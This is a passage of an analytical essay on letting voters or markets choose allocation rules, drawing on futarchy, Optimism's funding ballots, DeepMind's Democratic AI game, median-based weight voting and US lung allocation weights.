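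In *Futarchy Details*, Hanson describes a related problem as the hardest he knows of. Suppose an organisation measures its success by the capital people invest in it over 20 years, and has raised $100 so far. Someone offers another $1 for 60% ownership. If nothing else changes, the offer passes because it raises total investment, even though the existing owners lose control. Hanson considers laws, social norms and early commitments that would forbid such proposals, but isn't sure what would work best. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists further ways to raise the pass price without creating matching value, and concludes that a robust system needs human reviewers. The city would then have to decide who appoints them, which restores some of the discretion futarchy was supposed to remove.

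### Traders with something to gain

A care company that would earn $500,000 from evening visits might be willing to lose $50,000 pushing up the pass price. Hanson replies that other traders who know the company's motive will sell it overpriced contracts until the price falls again. If they don't know how strong the motive is, they will sometimes underestimate it and sometimes overestimate it, so the errors should cancel out on average. The easy profits should also attract better-informed traders. Hanson cites laboratory and field studies in which manipulation did not make prices less accurate.

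This argument holds only if other traders have enough money and knowledge to bet against the company. A market on national policy might attract them, but a market on one city's visiting hours might have a dozen traders, half of whom work for the company. Hanson would subsidise trading, perhaps by about a third of the value that proposals add on average. The city would have to decide whether better forecasts about visiting hours were worth the money.

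Hanson's wish to have insiders trade raises another difficulty. *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he thinks insider trading is the whole point of prediction markets, while two of the main platforms are trying to stop it. It would be strange to trust a councillor with home care if she could bet secretly on her own decisions. Hanson has a partial answer. In his example of a company that uses markets to decide whether to dismiss its chief executive, the executive can trade, but only under his own name. The law may prevent even that. *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026) discusses a recent Minnesota law that makes prediction markets a crime.

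### Whether voters can write down what they value

Under futarchy, voters need to know less about policies but much more about their own values. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson recommends using one standard measure for almost all big choices, so anything the measure omits would be left out of almost every big decision.

He would build the formula gradually, with representatives starting from GDP and considering amendments. Supporters of an amendment would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new formula gets right, and opponents would point to choices that the old one gets right. He would ask several independent commissions to rank things that are hard to measure, such as the beauty of a city centre, and use the median ranking. Violations of basic rights, such as cameras in bedrooms, could carry a large penalty in the formula, or courts could block the policies that cause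 them.

The gradual approach is sensible because people often find it easier to judge an example than to choose an exponent. It still puts some very odd questions on the ballot. Hanson suggests, for illustration, giving a person anywhere in the world 10% of a citizen's weight, and giving allies, possible children and likely migrants 50%. The formula needs a number for each group, but few voters have a view on whether a possible child should count for 50% or 40%.

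Representatives could also write a policy into the formula by adding a huge bonus if a particular road gets built. Hanson would let courts strike out such terms. At worst, he says, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy.

### What happened in trials

Hanson reports that MetaDAO, an online organisation, had used futarchy for key decisions for about a year, and that a foreign government health body he could not name had been trying it for about as long. A trial at the data-storage network Filecoin was further from his design, because traders forecast the funders' decisions rather than the effects of funding. According to *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets*, they predicted which projects would end up among the top and bottom 10% in a funding round.

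Optimism, whose members have also voted on algorithms, tested a version of futarchy in 2025. Optimism governs a group of blockchains called the Superchain and awards grants in its own currency, OP. It asked forecasters how much the dollar value of users' deposits in each project would rise if the project received 100,000 OP. Forecasters bought UP tokens if they thought the current estimate was too low and DOWN tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest estimates won grants. Optimism's Grants Council also chose five from the same list of projects.

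Forecasters used play money, although the best of them could win real OP. Optimism also left out half of Hanson's test, because it did not compare each estimate with the growth expected without a grant. A project that would have grown anyway could therefore beat one that needed the grant to grow.

Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 forecasters, excluding 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters and the council agreed on two of their five projects. Over 84 days, deposits in the forecasters' five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's original top five. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The forecasters picked the two best performers but also the worst of the projects either group chose. Because the two lists differed by only three projects,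 one lucky pick could explain the result.

The forecasts were far too high. The five winners' predicted gains add up to about $239 million, while a member of the council put the actual gain at about $31 million. Some projects' forecasts were more exaggerated than others, which could have changed the ranking. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, but its deposits on the Superchain stayed at zero. The council had ranked it second. Optimism suggested that play money had encouraged inflated forecasts because nobody could lose anything real, and that some participants may have traded to win grants for their favourite projects.

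The same council member objected that the council was a poor comparison because it normally studies detailed plans and had received little more than a list of names. Someone replied on the forum that the council had been free to run its usual application process. The council member also pointed out that deposits can rise in dollar value without anyone depositing more, because the dollar falls or the deposited currencies become more expensive. Uniswap, Optimism's partner in the experiment, planned its own version with a different question and no restriction to play money.

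## Ballots that offer complete algorithms

In the same year that Optimism's forecasters picked projects by predicting one number for each, its members voted on the formulas that divide its Retro Funding money. Retro Funding pays software projects in OP for work that has already proved useful. In earlier rounds, members had voted on the projects themselves or, as in Round 4, on metrics. For Season 7, they would choose a scoring algorithm once, and it would be used to reward each month's results from February to July 2025.

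According to Optimism's *Season 7*, up to 8 million OP would go to "onchain builders", whose applications run on the Superchain, and up to 8 million more to the makers of developer tools such as compilers and debuggers. A separate ballot for each group offered three algorithms. The voters were "badgeholders", members of the Citizens' House. The quorum of 44 was 30% of the badgeholders, so there were about 146 in total.

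### What each algorithm rewarded

Carl Cervone of Open Source Observer, which built the algorithms, posted the onchain builders' ballot in *Retro Funding S7* under the name cerv1.eth. All three options used the same four measurements of a project: the value of users' deposits, the number of transactions, the fees users paid and the number of monthly users. The options differed mainly in how they compared one month with the next. *Adoption* is this month's figure. *Growth* is the increase since last month, or zero if the figure fell. *Retention* is the lower of the two months' figures. Open Source Observer's *S7* illustrates these measures with the transactions of two projects.

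| | Last month | This month | Adoption | Growth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Second project | 15,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

If Optimism divided a pot between these two in proportion to adoption, the first would get 60%. Dividing it by growth would give the first everything, and dividing it by retention would give each half, even though the first is growing and the second is shrinking.

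The real algorithms mixed adoption, growth and retention. *Superscale* gave most weight to adoption, and *Acceleratooor* to growth. Both also favoured deposits and transactions over the other measurements. *Goldilocks* weighted the four measurements about evenly and gave most weight to retention. Each algorithm rescaled every figure to a number between 0 and 1, multiplied it by the weights and combined a project's numbers into a single score. Each project received money in proportion to its score, subject to any upper and lower limits on payments. Optimism's Foundation set those limits, which were not on the ballot.

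A software library has no deposits or transactions of its own, so cerv1.eth's second ballot, also called *Retro Funding S7*, offered algorithms that trace who relies on which tool:

1. Each onchain project starts with some "trust", based on its transactions, fees and users over the past 180 days. Tools and developers also start with some, based on their own records.
2. The project passes trust to the tools whose code it uses, and to the developers who write its own code.
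3. Those developers pass trust to the tools they contribute to, discuss or mark with a star on GitHub, a site for sharing code.
4. The algorithm repeats the passing, and combines the result with the starting values to score each tool.

*Arcturus* favoured tools that many projects already depend on. *Bellatrix* favoured fast-growing tools, steeply discounted older activity and gave more weight to packages in the programming language Rust than to those from npm, a library of JavaScript code. *Canopus* gave more weight to developers' activity on GitHub.

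Voters also saw which five projects would have ranked highest under each algorithm. Applicants for the current round were still signing up, so Open Source Observer ran the simulation on past applicants.

| Ballot | Option | Simulated top five | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onchain builders | Goldilocks | Aerodrome, Zora, Aave, Layer3, LI.FI | 53 |
| | Superscale | Aerodrome, Aave, Virtuals Protocol, Moonwell, Zora | 36 |
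| | Acceleratooor | Aave, Aerodrome, Virtuals Protocol, Compound Finance, Paragraph | 16 |
| Developer tools | Arcturus | Ethers.js, OpenZeppelin, wevm, Hardhat, Prettier Solidity | 51 |
| | Canopus | wevm, Foundry, Ethers.js, OpenZeppelin, DefiLlama | 45 |
| | Bellatrix | wevm, Ethers.js, OpenZeppelin, Hardhat, Foundry | 13 |

Approval voting ran from 27 February to 6 March 2025. The quorum was 44 badgeholders, and the winner needed at least 22 approvals. Goldilocks and Arcturus easily passed that threshold. Turnout was roughly twice the quorum on both ballots, or about 91 voters for onchain builders and 95 for developer tools. About 58% of voters therefore approved of Goldilocks and 54% of Arcturus.

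Most voters marked only one option. The 91 voters gave 105 approvals, so if everyone marked at least one option, no more than 14 people marked two or three. The developer tools ballot gives the same maximum. Arcturus beat Canopus by only six marks on that ballot, and if seven more Arcturus supporters had also marked Canopus, Canopus would have won by 52 to 51. One badgeholder who marked both explained that Canopus had the better aim because it rewarded collaboration, but that Arcturus was also acceptable because the data might be too weak to measure collaboration. Approval voting is well suited to recording that kind of judgement.

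### Why Optimism stopped the votes

In Season 8, Optimism kept the algorithms but stopped holding votes on them. Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* concludes that voting on algorithms "is not effective", but it is much more positive about the algorithms themselves. Builders liked regular monthly payments, and some found measurements more credible than members' opinions. Open Source Observer would maintain the algorithms under the Foundation's oversight, and members would vote only on the programme's budget and scope. They could refuse to fund the programme if they disliked the results.

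Optimism's first reason was that the options were too abstract. Badgeholders reported trouble understanding the technical and philosophical trade-offs, and voters who don't understand the options can't hold the programme to account.

The forum thread under Carl's *Retro Funding S7* suggests a somewhat different complaint. One badgeholder voted for Superscale and Arcturus on the grounds that the programme exists to reward usefulness already shown, but objected to having "extremely little control". This voter wanted the algorithms to deduct a project's revenue from its score, pay more for open-source work, and ignore GitHub stars because anyone can manufacture them. No option did all this. Another voter, who marked both Arcturus and Canopus, wanted "more winners, rather than different winners", meaning a flatter distribution of the money, which the ballot didn't offer either. Both seem to have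 understood a good deal, but the ballot didn't let them vote on the parts of the algorithm they had opinions about.

The second reason was that many voters chose whichever algorithm did best by their favourite projects. Optimism doesn't say how many did so, but it sees this as a return to the problems of voting on projects directly. The ballot made this very easy by printing the names of the likely winners under each option. It was like the web page that shows every resident her own weekly hours of home care, except that voters saw how their favourite projects would fare rather than how they would fare themselves.

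But looking at the winners can also be a sensible way to judge an algorithm. If a developer knows that everyone in her field relies on Foundry, and sees that Arcturus leaves it out of the top five, she has learned something about Arcturus. Hanson recommends much the same test for amendments to a welfare formula. The test is fair only if she would judge the algorithm the same way if Foundry belonged to a rival, and Optimism's account doesn't show which voters would. Some had a reason to judge differently depending on who benefited. At least one member who debated the season's budget also had a project that had applied for money in an earlier round.

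Optimism's third reason was stability, since builders can't plan around rewards if an election could change the algorithm every season. A developer in the forum thread said he had spent several years on a debugger and timed its open-source release for early March 2025 in the hope of receiving Retro Funding. He argued for Bellatrix, the algorithm that would have helped new tools most, but it came last with 13 approvals.

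This argument is weaker against what Optimism actually did. Members voted once on each algorithm, and the people who maintained the algorithms made the later changes. Cervone (2025), in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round*, promised refinements until July, and *Improving metrics and evaluation algos for Retro Funding* (2025) invited anyone to propose some through GitHub. During the season the developers began to count a type of bundled transaction that the first version had missed, and changed how they weighted the links between projects and tools. Optimism thinks both changes made the results more accurate, but the money was distributed using a version that members had not voted on. This can happen whenever developers keep improving an algorithm after the vote, whoever writes the improvements.

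The verdict rests on two ballots with fewer than 100 voters each. The voters had chosen to help govern a blockchain organisation, and some could discuss decay parameters with the author, so it is a bad sign that even they struggled. A random group of residents would probably find Arcturus harder still. On the other hand, the city's choice between Admissions and Need takes one sentence to state, while Arcturus and Canopus are the same algorithm with different settings, and their top fives share three tools. Optimism also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same people would have done better with more time, a plainer ballot, or no names under the options.

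### What happened to the programme

The programme has since stopped, for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm votes. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced in January that Retro Funding would pause for at least 12 months while Optimism focused on business customers and its core software. Its *Guide to Season 9* (2026) added that letting the community allocate money no longer suited Optimism's business or governance strategy. Voters would instead hold OP Labs, the company that develops the software, to account. *Governance Review #81* (Gonzalez, 2026), written for L2BEAT, a participant in Optimism's governance, called the change pragmatic but noted that it leaves less room for experiments and for the community.

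In June 2026, Optimism paused the Citizens' House indefinitely in its *Governance Update #12*, partly because participation was low and falling. Participation had been higher in early 2025, when more than 60% of badgeholders voted on the algorithms. Two months after the pause, Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) forecast that no OP from Retro Funding would enter circulation before May 2027. About 778 million OP remain in its reserve.

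Optimism had already ended the votes on algorithms while the programme was still running, and it ended the programme when it wanted to spend its money differently, so the closure does not prove that voting on algorithms failed. But the vote had little protection, because other people decided whether there would be any money for the badgeholders to divide.

### Voting after living under the rules

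Badgeholders had to judge algorithms that had never been used to pay anyone, but in an experiment at DeepMind, people voted on rules only after playing under them. An AI had designed one of the rules to win their votes. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which used an online investment game for four players. In every round, one player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

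Three of the rules came from political philosophy. The *strict egalitarian* rule divides the fund equally. The *libertarian* rule returns to each player 1.6 times what she put in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a poor player who gives everything earns more than a rich one who gives half. Suppose the rich player puts in 6 of her 10 coins and the others each put in all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 18 coins to 28.8, and the rules divide it as follows.

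| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each poorer player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Libertarian | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.8 | 8.0 |

These payments affect how much players contribute. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 of every coin she contributes, so she earns more by keeping her coins and taking her share of what the others put in. In a first experiment with 756 players, contributions under this rule fell from round to round. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule, which gives everyone a return on her own coins but leaves the poor players far behind. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat, which left less to share.

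Koster and colleagues wanted a rule that would win more votes than any of these. Training an AI on live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so they worked in a loop:

1. They recorded people playing the game (about 4,000 pilot records in all) and trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted.
2. An AI tried different ways of dividing the fund among the simulated players, and learned from their votes which ones they preferred.
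3. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival one, and voted between them.
4. The new records went back into the simulated players, and the training started again.

The human players knew from early on that they would vote. Each group played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten under each rival rule, and then four more for money under one of the two. Each rule's chance of governing those last rounds equalled its share of the vote, so the AI's rule had a 75% chance if three of the four players voted for it. Every vote changed the odds, and nobody could gain by voting for the rule she liked less, so the voting method was strategyproof.

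| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 (66%) |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 (61%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 (55%) |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 421 of 736 (57%) |
| Human referees | 62% of 244 voters |

The first three comparisons come from one experiment. Koster and colleagues report 2,508 participants, although the votes add up to 3,260. The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

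The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but is harsher. It rewards people for the fraction of their coins that they contribute, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The human referees based payouts less on contributions, and gave poor players too little credit for putting in most of what they had. The AI's rule lost its clear advantage when the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 2 each. It got 47% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to half to show that players preferred either.

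The rule trained on self-interested players is the most informative case for voting. Where endowments were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players ended up worse off as well. They could see this because they had played ten rounds under the rule. On a printed ballot, it might have looked sure to win, since voters who had only read a description would have had to predict these effects.

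### What the game leaves out

Players could also vote for whichever rule had paid them best, much as Optimism's members voted for whichever algorithm paid their favourites. Koster and colleagues treat those preferences as what the AI should learn, while Optimism treated them as a failure. Both views can be right. In the game, the four players own the fund and nobody else has a stake in it, so a rule they like is a good rule for the purpose. Optimism's badgeholders were spending a common budget to reward useful work, and their fondness for a project is poor evidence that it was useful. Robinson distinguishes disagreements that need a compromise from those that need the truth, and a vote based on personal results suits the first kind much better.

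Home care has some of each. It also gives much slower feedback than a half-hour game. If the city ran Admissions for a year and then Need for a year, most residents would stay healthy throughout and learn very little about either, and the few who did learn something might do so by being hospitalised. The city would still learn from a trial how carers and families respond, and a surprise like the one that sank the self-interested rule might show up in the totals even if most voters never felt it themselves.

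Koster and colleagues raised several objections to their own method. The poor outnumbered the rich in the unequal games, so majority preference happened to favour the disadvantaged. Elsewhere it might favour a majority over a vulnerable minority, so the team suggests adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective. The players also didn't know whether a person or a machine was dividing the fund, and might have preferred a person if they had. The team calls the method a way to research policies and rejects "AI government", in which machines would make policy with no human intervention.

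In *Deep mechanism design*, a review by an overlapping team, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) write that training an AI on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leaders. They also point to a weakness in the training. The lottery makes honesty the best strategy for someone who cares only about the last four rounds. But someone who knows that her behaviour will train the next version may play or vote differently to influence it, and nothing in the method prevents this.

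Koster and colleagues had to choose the rival rules, and an AI trained on records of play under those rules might inherit the researchers' ideas about what a good rule looks like. A later method called HCMD-zero starts from a random rule instead. People play two games under that rule and vote for the one they preferred. Because chance makes the games go differently, the votes give some information about what people like. The researchers train simulated players on these votes, use them to find a slightly better rule, and repeat the process with that rule and new people. Tacchetti and colleagues report that after about seven cycles the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by humans.

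Another method accounts for players adapting to a rule while the rule adapts to them. Simulated players learn quickly in an inner loop, and the rule changes slowly in an outer loop, after many batches of players have adjusted to it. The resulting rule also encouraged contributions when real people played under it. Families in a city will adapt too. Once they learn what makes the system predict a hospital stay, the Admissions rule will have different effects, which a forecast based on last year's behaviour would miss.

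### Whether voters can tell what an algorithm does

Anyone who puts an algorithm on a ballot has to describe it, and the Optimism case shows how easily a description goes wrong. One badgeholder asked whether a higher setting for "time decay" would make scores change more from month to month. That is what the name suggests, but the setting worked the other way. It was a half-life in years, so an event *t* years old counted for

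2^(−*t*/*h*)

of its original weight, where *h* is the setting. With *h* at 0.8, a contribution from a year ago keeps 42% of its weight. With *h* at 0.5, it keeps 25%. The three algorithms used these two values. Carl replied that the badgeholder's intuition was right and that the setting perhaps needed a clearer name.

The documentation for the onchain builders' algorithms contains a second mistake. The algorithms combined a project's numbers by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Open Source Observer writes that this somewhat penalises "spiky" projects, which do very well on one measure and badly on others. The formula as written does the reverse. If one project scores 1 and 0 and another scores 0.5 and 0.5, a plain average gives both 0.5, but this formula gives the uneven project 0.71 and the balanced one 0.5. A member who chose Goldilocks because its description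 promised support for balanced projects would have been voting for weights that favoured them and an averaging formula that favoured uneven ones. Testing the formula on two invented projects reveals the mistake in a minute, but almost nobody would notice it by reading the ballot.

So voters aren't solely to blame for difficulty with technical options. Before a ballot goes out, someone other than the designers should run small cases through the algorithm and check that the results match the description.

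Asking voters whether they feel they understand a rule is not enough either. After the investment game, players rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian one, which just divides the fund equally. Koster and colleagues call this perhaps incongruous. One possible explanation is that under equal division a player's income depends mostly on what the other three do, so she can know the rule and still be unable to predict what she will earn. A better test would give voters a case and ask what the rule would pay.

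Designers can make that test easier to pass. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave their AI no memory of earlier rounds, so that a two-dimensional chart could show its whole rule, which determined who got what from how much the rich player and the others contributed. The human referees could consider past behaviour but still lost to the AI. This result is encouraging, though a four-player game is far simpler than the way trust passes through Optimism's network of tools. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that making a powerful system easy to interpret may make it less powerful.

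Previews are an obvious way to help voters judge a complicated algorithm, but Optimism's had two faults. First, the top-five lists were too similar for voters to learn much about what they were choosing between. Aerodrome and Aave appeared in all three lists for onchain builders, and Ethers.js, OpenZeppelin and wevm in all three for developer tools. Second, the previews ranked past applicants. Only about a third of the onchain builders that eventually won money had won any in the earlier round, and Zora, which ranked second in the Goldilocks preview, did not apply.

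A more useful preview would show only the cases where the options differ most, with the names removed. Ana, whom Need favours, and Ben, whom Admissions favours, are examples. They show a resident how the two rules differ without revealing whether either of them is her neighbour. But whoever chooses the cases could influence the vote. A campaign for Need would show only people like Ana, so the city would have to draw the cases at random from those where the rules disagree.

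Discussion could help too. The badgeholder who had misread the decay setting discovered the mistake by asking, though only people who followed the thread would have seen the answer. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models will help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting. It is hard to say whether discussion would have helped with Arcturus and Canopus, because it mostly consists of describing rules, and Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes choose differently when they hear a rule described than when they learn it by experience.

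Optimism suggested asking an easier question. In one experiment, onchain builders ranked the tools their projects depend on, and Optimism thinks such rankings could guide the people who design the algorithms. A builder knows from daily work whether she could manage without Foundry, and she can answer without knowing what a half-life is. But someone would still have to turn her ranking into an algorithm, and she would have no vote on how they did it.

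## Ballots on numerical weights

Voters who find a ready-made algorithm too rigid could set one of its numbers themselves. Suppose the city will score its five policies on the total gain in healthy years and the gain of the worst-off district, and asks residents only how to weigh one against the other. Each resident writes down a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and a policy's score is

*w* × (total gain) + (1 − *w*) × (worst-off district's gain).

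A resident who cares only about the total writes 1, and one who cares only about the worst-off district writes 0.

| Policy | Total gain | Worst-off district | Score at *w* = 0.2 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 36 | 60 | **84** |
| B | 80 | 50 | 56 | **65** | 74 |
| C | 60 | 60 | **60** | 60 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 54 | 57.2 | 62 | 66.8 |
| E | 55 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 53 |

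C wins at any weight below one third, B wins from there to 0.6, and A wins above 0.6. Residents who want 0.35 would therefore get the same policy as residents who want 0.59, but raising the weight from 0.59 to 0.61 would change the policy from B to A and leave the worst-off district with 30 fewer healthy years.

D doesn't win at any weight, although no other policy beats it on both goals. An even mix of B and C would bring 70 healthy years in total and 55 to the worst-off district, which is one more than D brings. The mix's score is the average of B's and C's scores, so at least one of those two always scores higher than D. A resident who prefers D therefore can't write down a weight that would make it win. She would need a different kind of ballot, such as one that sets a minimum. D would win if the city chose the policy with the largest total gain among those that bring the worst-off district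 at least 52 healthy years.

### Mean, median and exaggeration

Suppose five groups of equal size want weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.56 and the median is 0.5, so the city adopts B under either measure. But the last two groups prefer A. If they both report 1.0, the mean rises to 0.62 and A wins. The groups that want 0.2 and 0.4 can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the mean to 0.5. The city then adopts B again, but four of the five groups have misreported the weight they want.

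The median stays at 0.5 throughout. The group that wants 0.9 is already above the median, so writing a higher number changes nothing. It can move the median only by writing a number below 0.5, which would lower the median when the group wants it higher. Similarly, the groups below the median can only raise it when they want it lower. The group at 0.5 already has what it wants.

This reasoning assumes that preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each voter has a favourite weight and, on either side of it, likes weights less the further away they are. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that the median method is strategyproof for such voters. He also identified all the other strategyproof methods that ask only for favourite numbers and treat voters alike, and the mean isn't among them. These methods take the median of the voters' numbers together with some fixed numbers, now known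 as phantom votes. If the city added two phantom votes for 0, the median of the seven numbers would be 0.4. With four, it would be 0.2, the lowest weight any group asked for. A city could therefore lean towards its worst-off district without giving anyone a reason to lie, provided it announced the phantoms in advance.

Anyone who values policies by a weighted sum has single-peaked preferences here, because no weight puts B below both A and C. But suppose the group at 0.8 thinks half-measures like B waste money, so it ranks A first, C second and B last. If the group at 0.4 wanted 0.3 instead, the median would still be 0.5, and B would win. The group at 0.8 could then lower the median to 0.3 by writing 0, and C, its second choice, would win. Without single-peaked preferences, majority votes between policies can even form a cycle, in which each policy loses to another.

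The median is also the same whether an extreme ballot is exaggerated or sincere. If the last two groups sincerely came to believe that only the total matters, 40% of the city would have changed its mind and the result would be the same. That may be acceptable if it keeps ballots honest, but those residents could reasonably feel that their votes hadn't counted.

### The same weight in different units

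The effect of a weight depends on the units used for each goal, so a vote for 0.5 may not treat the two goals equally. Suppose the city's statisticians start to report the total gain in decades of healthy life and leave the worst-off district's gain in years. A's total is now 10, B's is 8 and C's is 6. At a weight of 0.5, A scores 15, B scores 29 and C scores 33, so C wins even though no forecast or vote has changed. To get B again, residents would have to choose a weight between about 0.83 and 0.94.

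A weight has no meaning unless the units are specified. The voter is choosing an exchange rate, such as how many healthy years in the city as a whole she would give up for one more in the worst-off district. A weight of 0.5 sets that rate at one for one if the city total and the district figure are both in years, but at ten for one if the city total is in decades.

A common remedy is to convert every goal to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best. Each goal's weight then depends on which results count as worst and best. Officials and doctors in the United States ran into this problem when they tried to weight the reasons for giving a patient a lung transplant.

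### Six weights for a donated lung

When an American donor's lungs become available, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them. Until 2023, it first sorted patients into classes, mostly by distance, then ranked those within each class by a "lung allocation score" for medical need. Patients whose hospital was within 250 nautical miles of the donor came first. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes how a patient 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90, who might die soon, ranked behind a patient within the 250-mile limit who had a score of 30.

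The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the policy, decided to replace the classes with a weighted sum of six attributes:

- *medical urgency*, or how long the patient would survive on the waiting list;
- *post-transplant survival*;
- *candidate biology*, meaning a blood type, antibodies or height that make a patient hard to match;
- being under 18;
- having donated an organ while alive;
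- *placement efficiency*, which covers distance and the cost of travel.

The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit, ran the US organ allocation system under a federal contract. In *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, UNOS staff separate clinical questions from ethical ones. They say that clinical data can't show how much efficiency should count against other goals, and they put that question of values to the public.

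From August to October 2020, anyone interested could compare the attributes two at a time on the OPTN's website. For each pair, a participant chose the more important attribute and rated the difference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The six attributes made 15 pairs, and the average participant took eight minutes. The *analytic hierarchy process* turns such answers into weights. If someone rates urgency twice as important as survival, survival three times as important as efficiency, and urgency six times as important as efficiency, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, the only percentages with those ratios. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method usually calculates weights that fit them only approximately.

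Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 people took part. Professionals at transplant hospitals made up 44%, and patients, a group that included families and donors, made up 31%. The rest were organ procurement staff, laboratory staff, other professionals and members of the general public. According to OPTN (2020), only 17% of the 57 patients, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

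The main results weighted the six groups equally, whatever their size. Laboratory staff were 4% of the participants, so each of them counted about 11 times as much as someone from a transplant hospital.

| Attribute | Old policy (estimated) | Public exercise | OPTN's lung committee | Adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% |
| Post-transplant survival | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% |
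| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% |
| Candidate biology | 5% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Prior living donor | – | 11% | 9% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The committee's published figures add up to only 91%. Candidate biology is the likeliest misprint, since 19% would complete the total.

The groups' rankings differed most at the top and bottom. Only hospital professionals ranked urgency first. Organ procurement staff put prior living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. Participants also divided 100% of the weight between urgency and survival alone. The existing score gave urgency 67%, compared with 56% from hospital professionals and 36% from the general public, and no group wanted to keep the existing balance. Opinions within groups varied far more than the averages suggest. Some patients rated urgency as extremely more important than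 survival and others rated the reverse, and averaging such answers produces a moderate weight that few of them may have wanted.

### Where the 81% came from

UNOS staff say that many people were shocked by how much distance counted under the old policy. Stewart and colleagues had estimated its hidden weights from 6,466 rankings that the computer produced in 2018 for lungs from adult donors. They fitted a points formula whose rankings had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones. In this formula, each point on the lung allocation score added 0.040 to a patient's total and each nautical mile subtracted 0.007, so being 143 nautical miles closer was worth 25 points of medical need.

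They measured an attribute's importance by the weighted gap between its best and worst values. The medical score ranged from 0 to 96, a weighted gap of 3.8. Distance ranged from 0 to 4,415 miles, a weighted gap of 30.9, or 81% of the total for all attributes. But hardly anyone would fly a lung 4,415 miles. With a maximum of 1,000 miles, distance falls to 48%. With 500, it falls to 32%, and medical need comes first with 35%. Alcorn mentions in a footnote that less extreme distances give a figure far below 81%.

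The public's weights had a similar weakness. The exercise defined post-transplant survival as living for one year, and the committee's chair pointed out that nearly all recipients do. When patients barely differ on an attribute, it does little to rank them, however high its weight. Several participants wrote that they were thinking of longer survival, or would have answered differently if asked about it, so the 19% weight for survival combines answers to at least two different questions.

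### How the committee used the answers

The public exercise was advisory. Alcorn reminded the lung committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and asked members to read the comments alongside the ratings. The committee could choose other weights, and the OPTN's board had to approve the policy.

At a meeting on 21 October 2020, UNOS staff translated the weights into exchange rates (OPTN 2020). Under the old policy, one day less of expected survival on the waiting list counted as much as being 1.2 miles closer to the donor. That day would count as much as 27 miles under the public's weights and 47 under the committee's. Under either set, a child anywhere in the country would rank ahead of an adult at the donor's hospital if the two were otherwise alike.

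One member found the distances unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers. UNOS had considered asking people to choose between detailed cases but decided that patients would find it easier to compare pairs of attributes. Some patients still found the exercise stressful and felt they were playing God.

The committee then discussed the pairs and took informal polls. Members ranked priority for children above medical urgency by 13 votes to 1, with one calling them equal. Ten of the 15 wanted to drop the priority for prior living donors, partly because very few such donors ever need a lung. That poll wasn't binding either, and the priority kept a weight of 5%.

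Before settling the weights, the committee also asked for simulations. In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) tested six sets of weights on two years of patients and donors. All six gave the same weights to children, biology and prior donors. They differed in how much efficiency counted and in whether urgency counted as much as survival or twice as much. In a simulation of the old policy, 435 patients died while waiting. The new weights reduced that number as follows.

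| Weight on placement efficiency | Deaths with urgency and survival equal | Deaths with urgency counting double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

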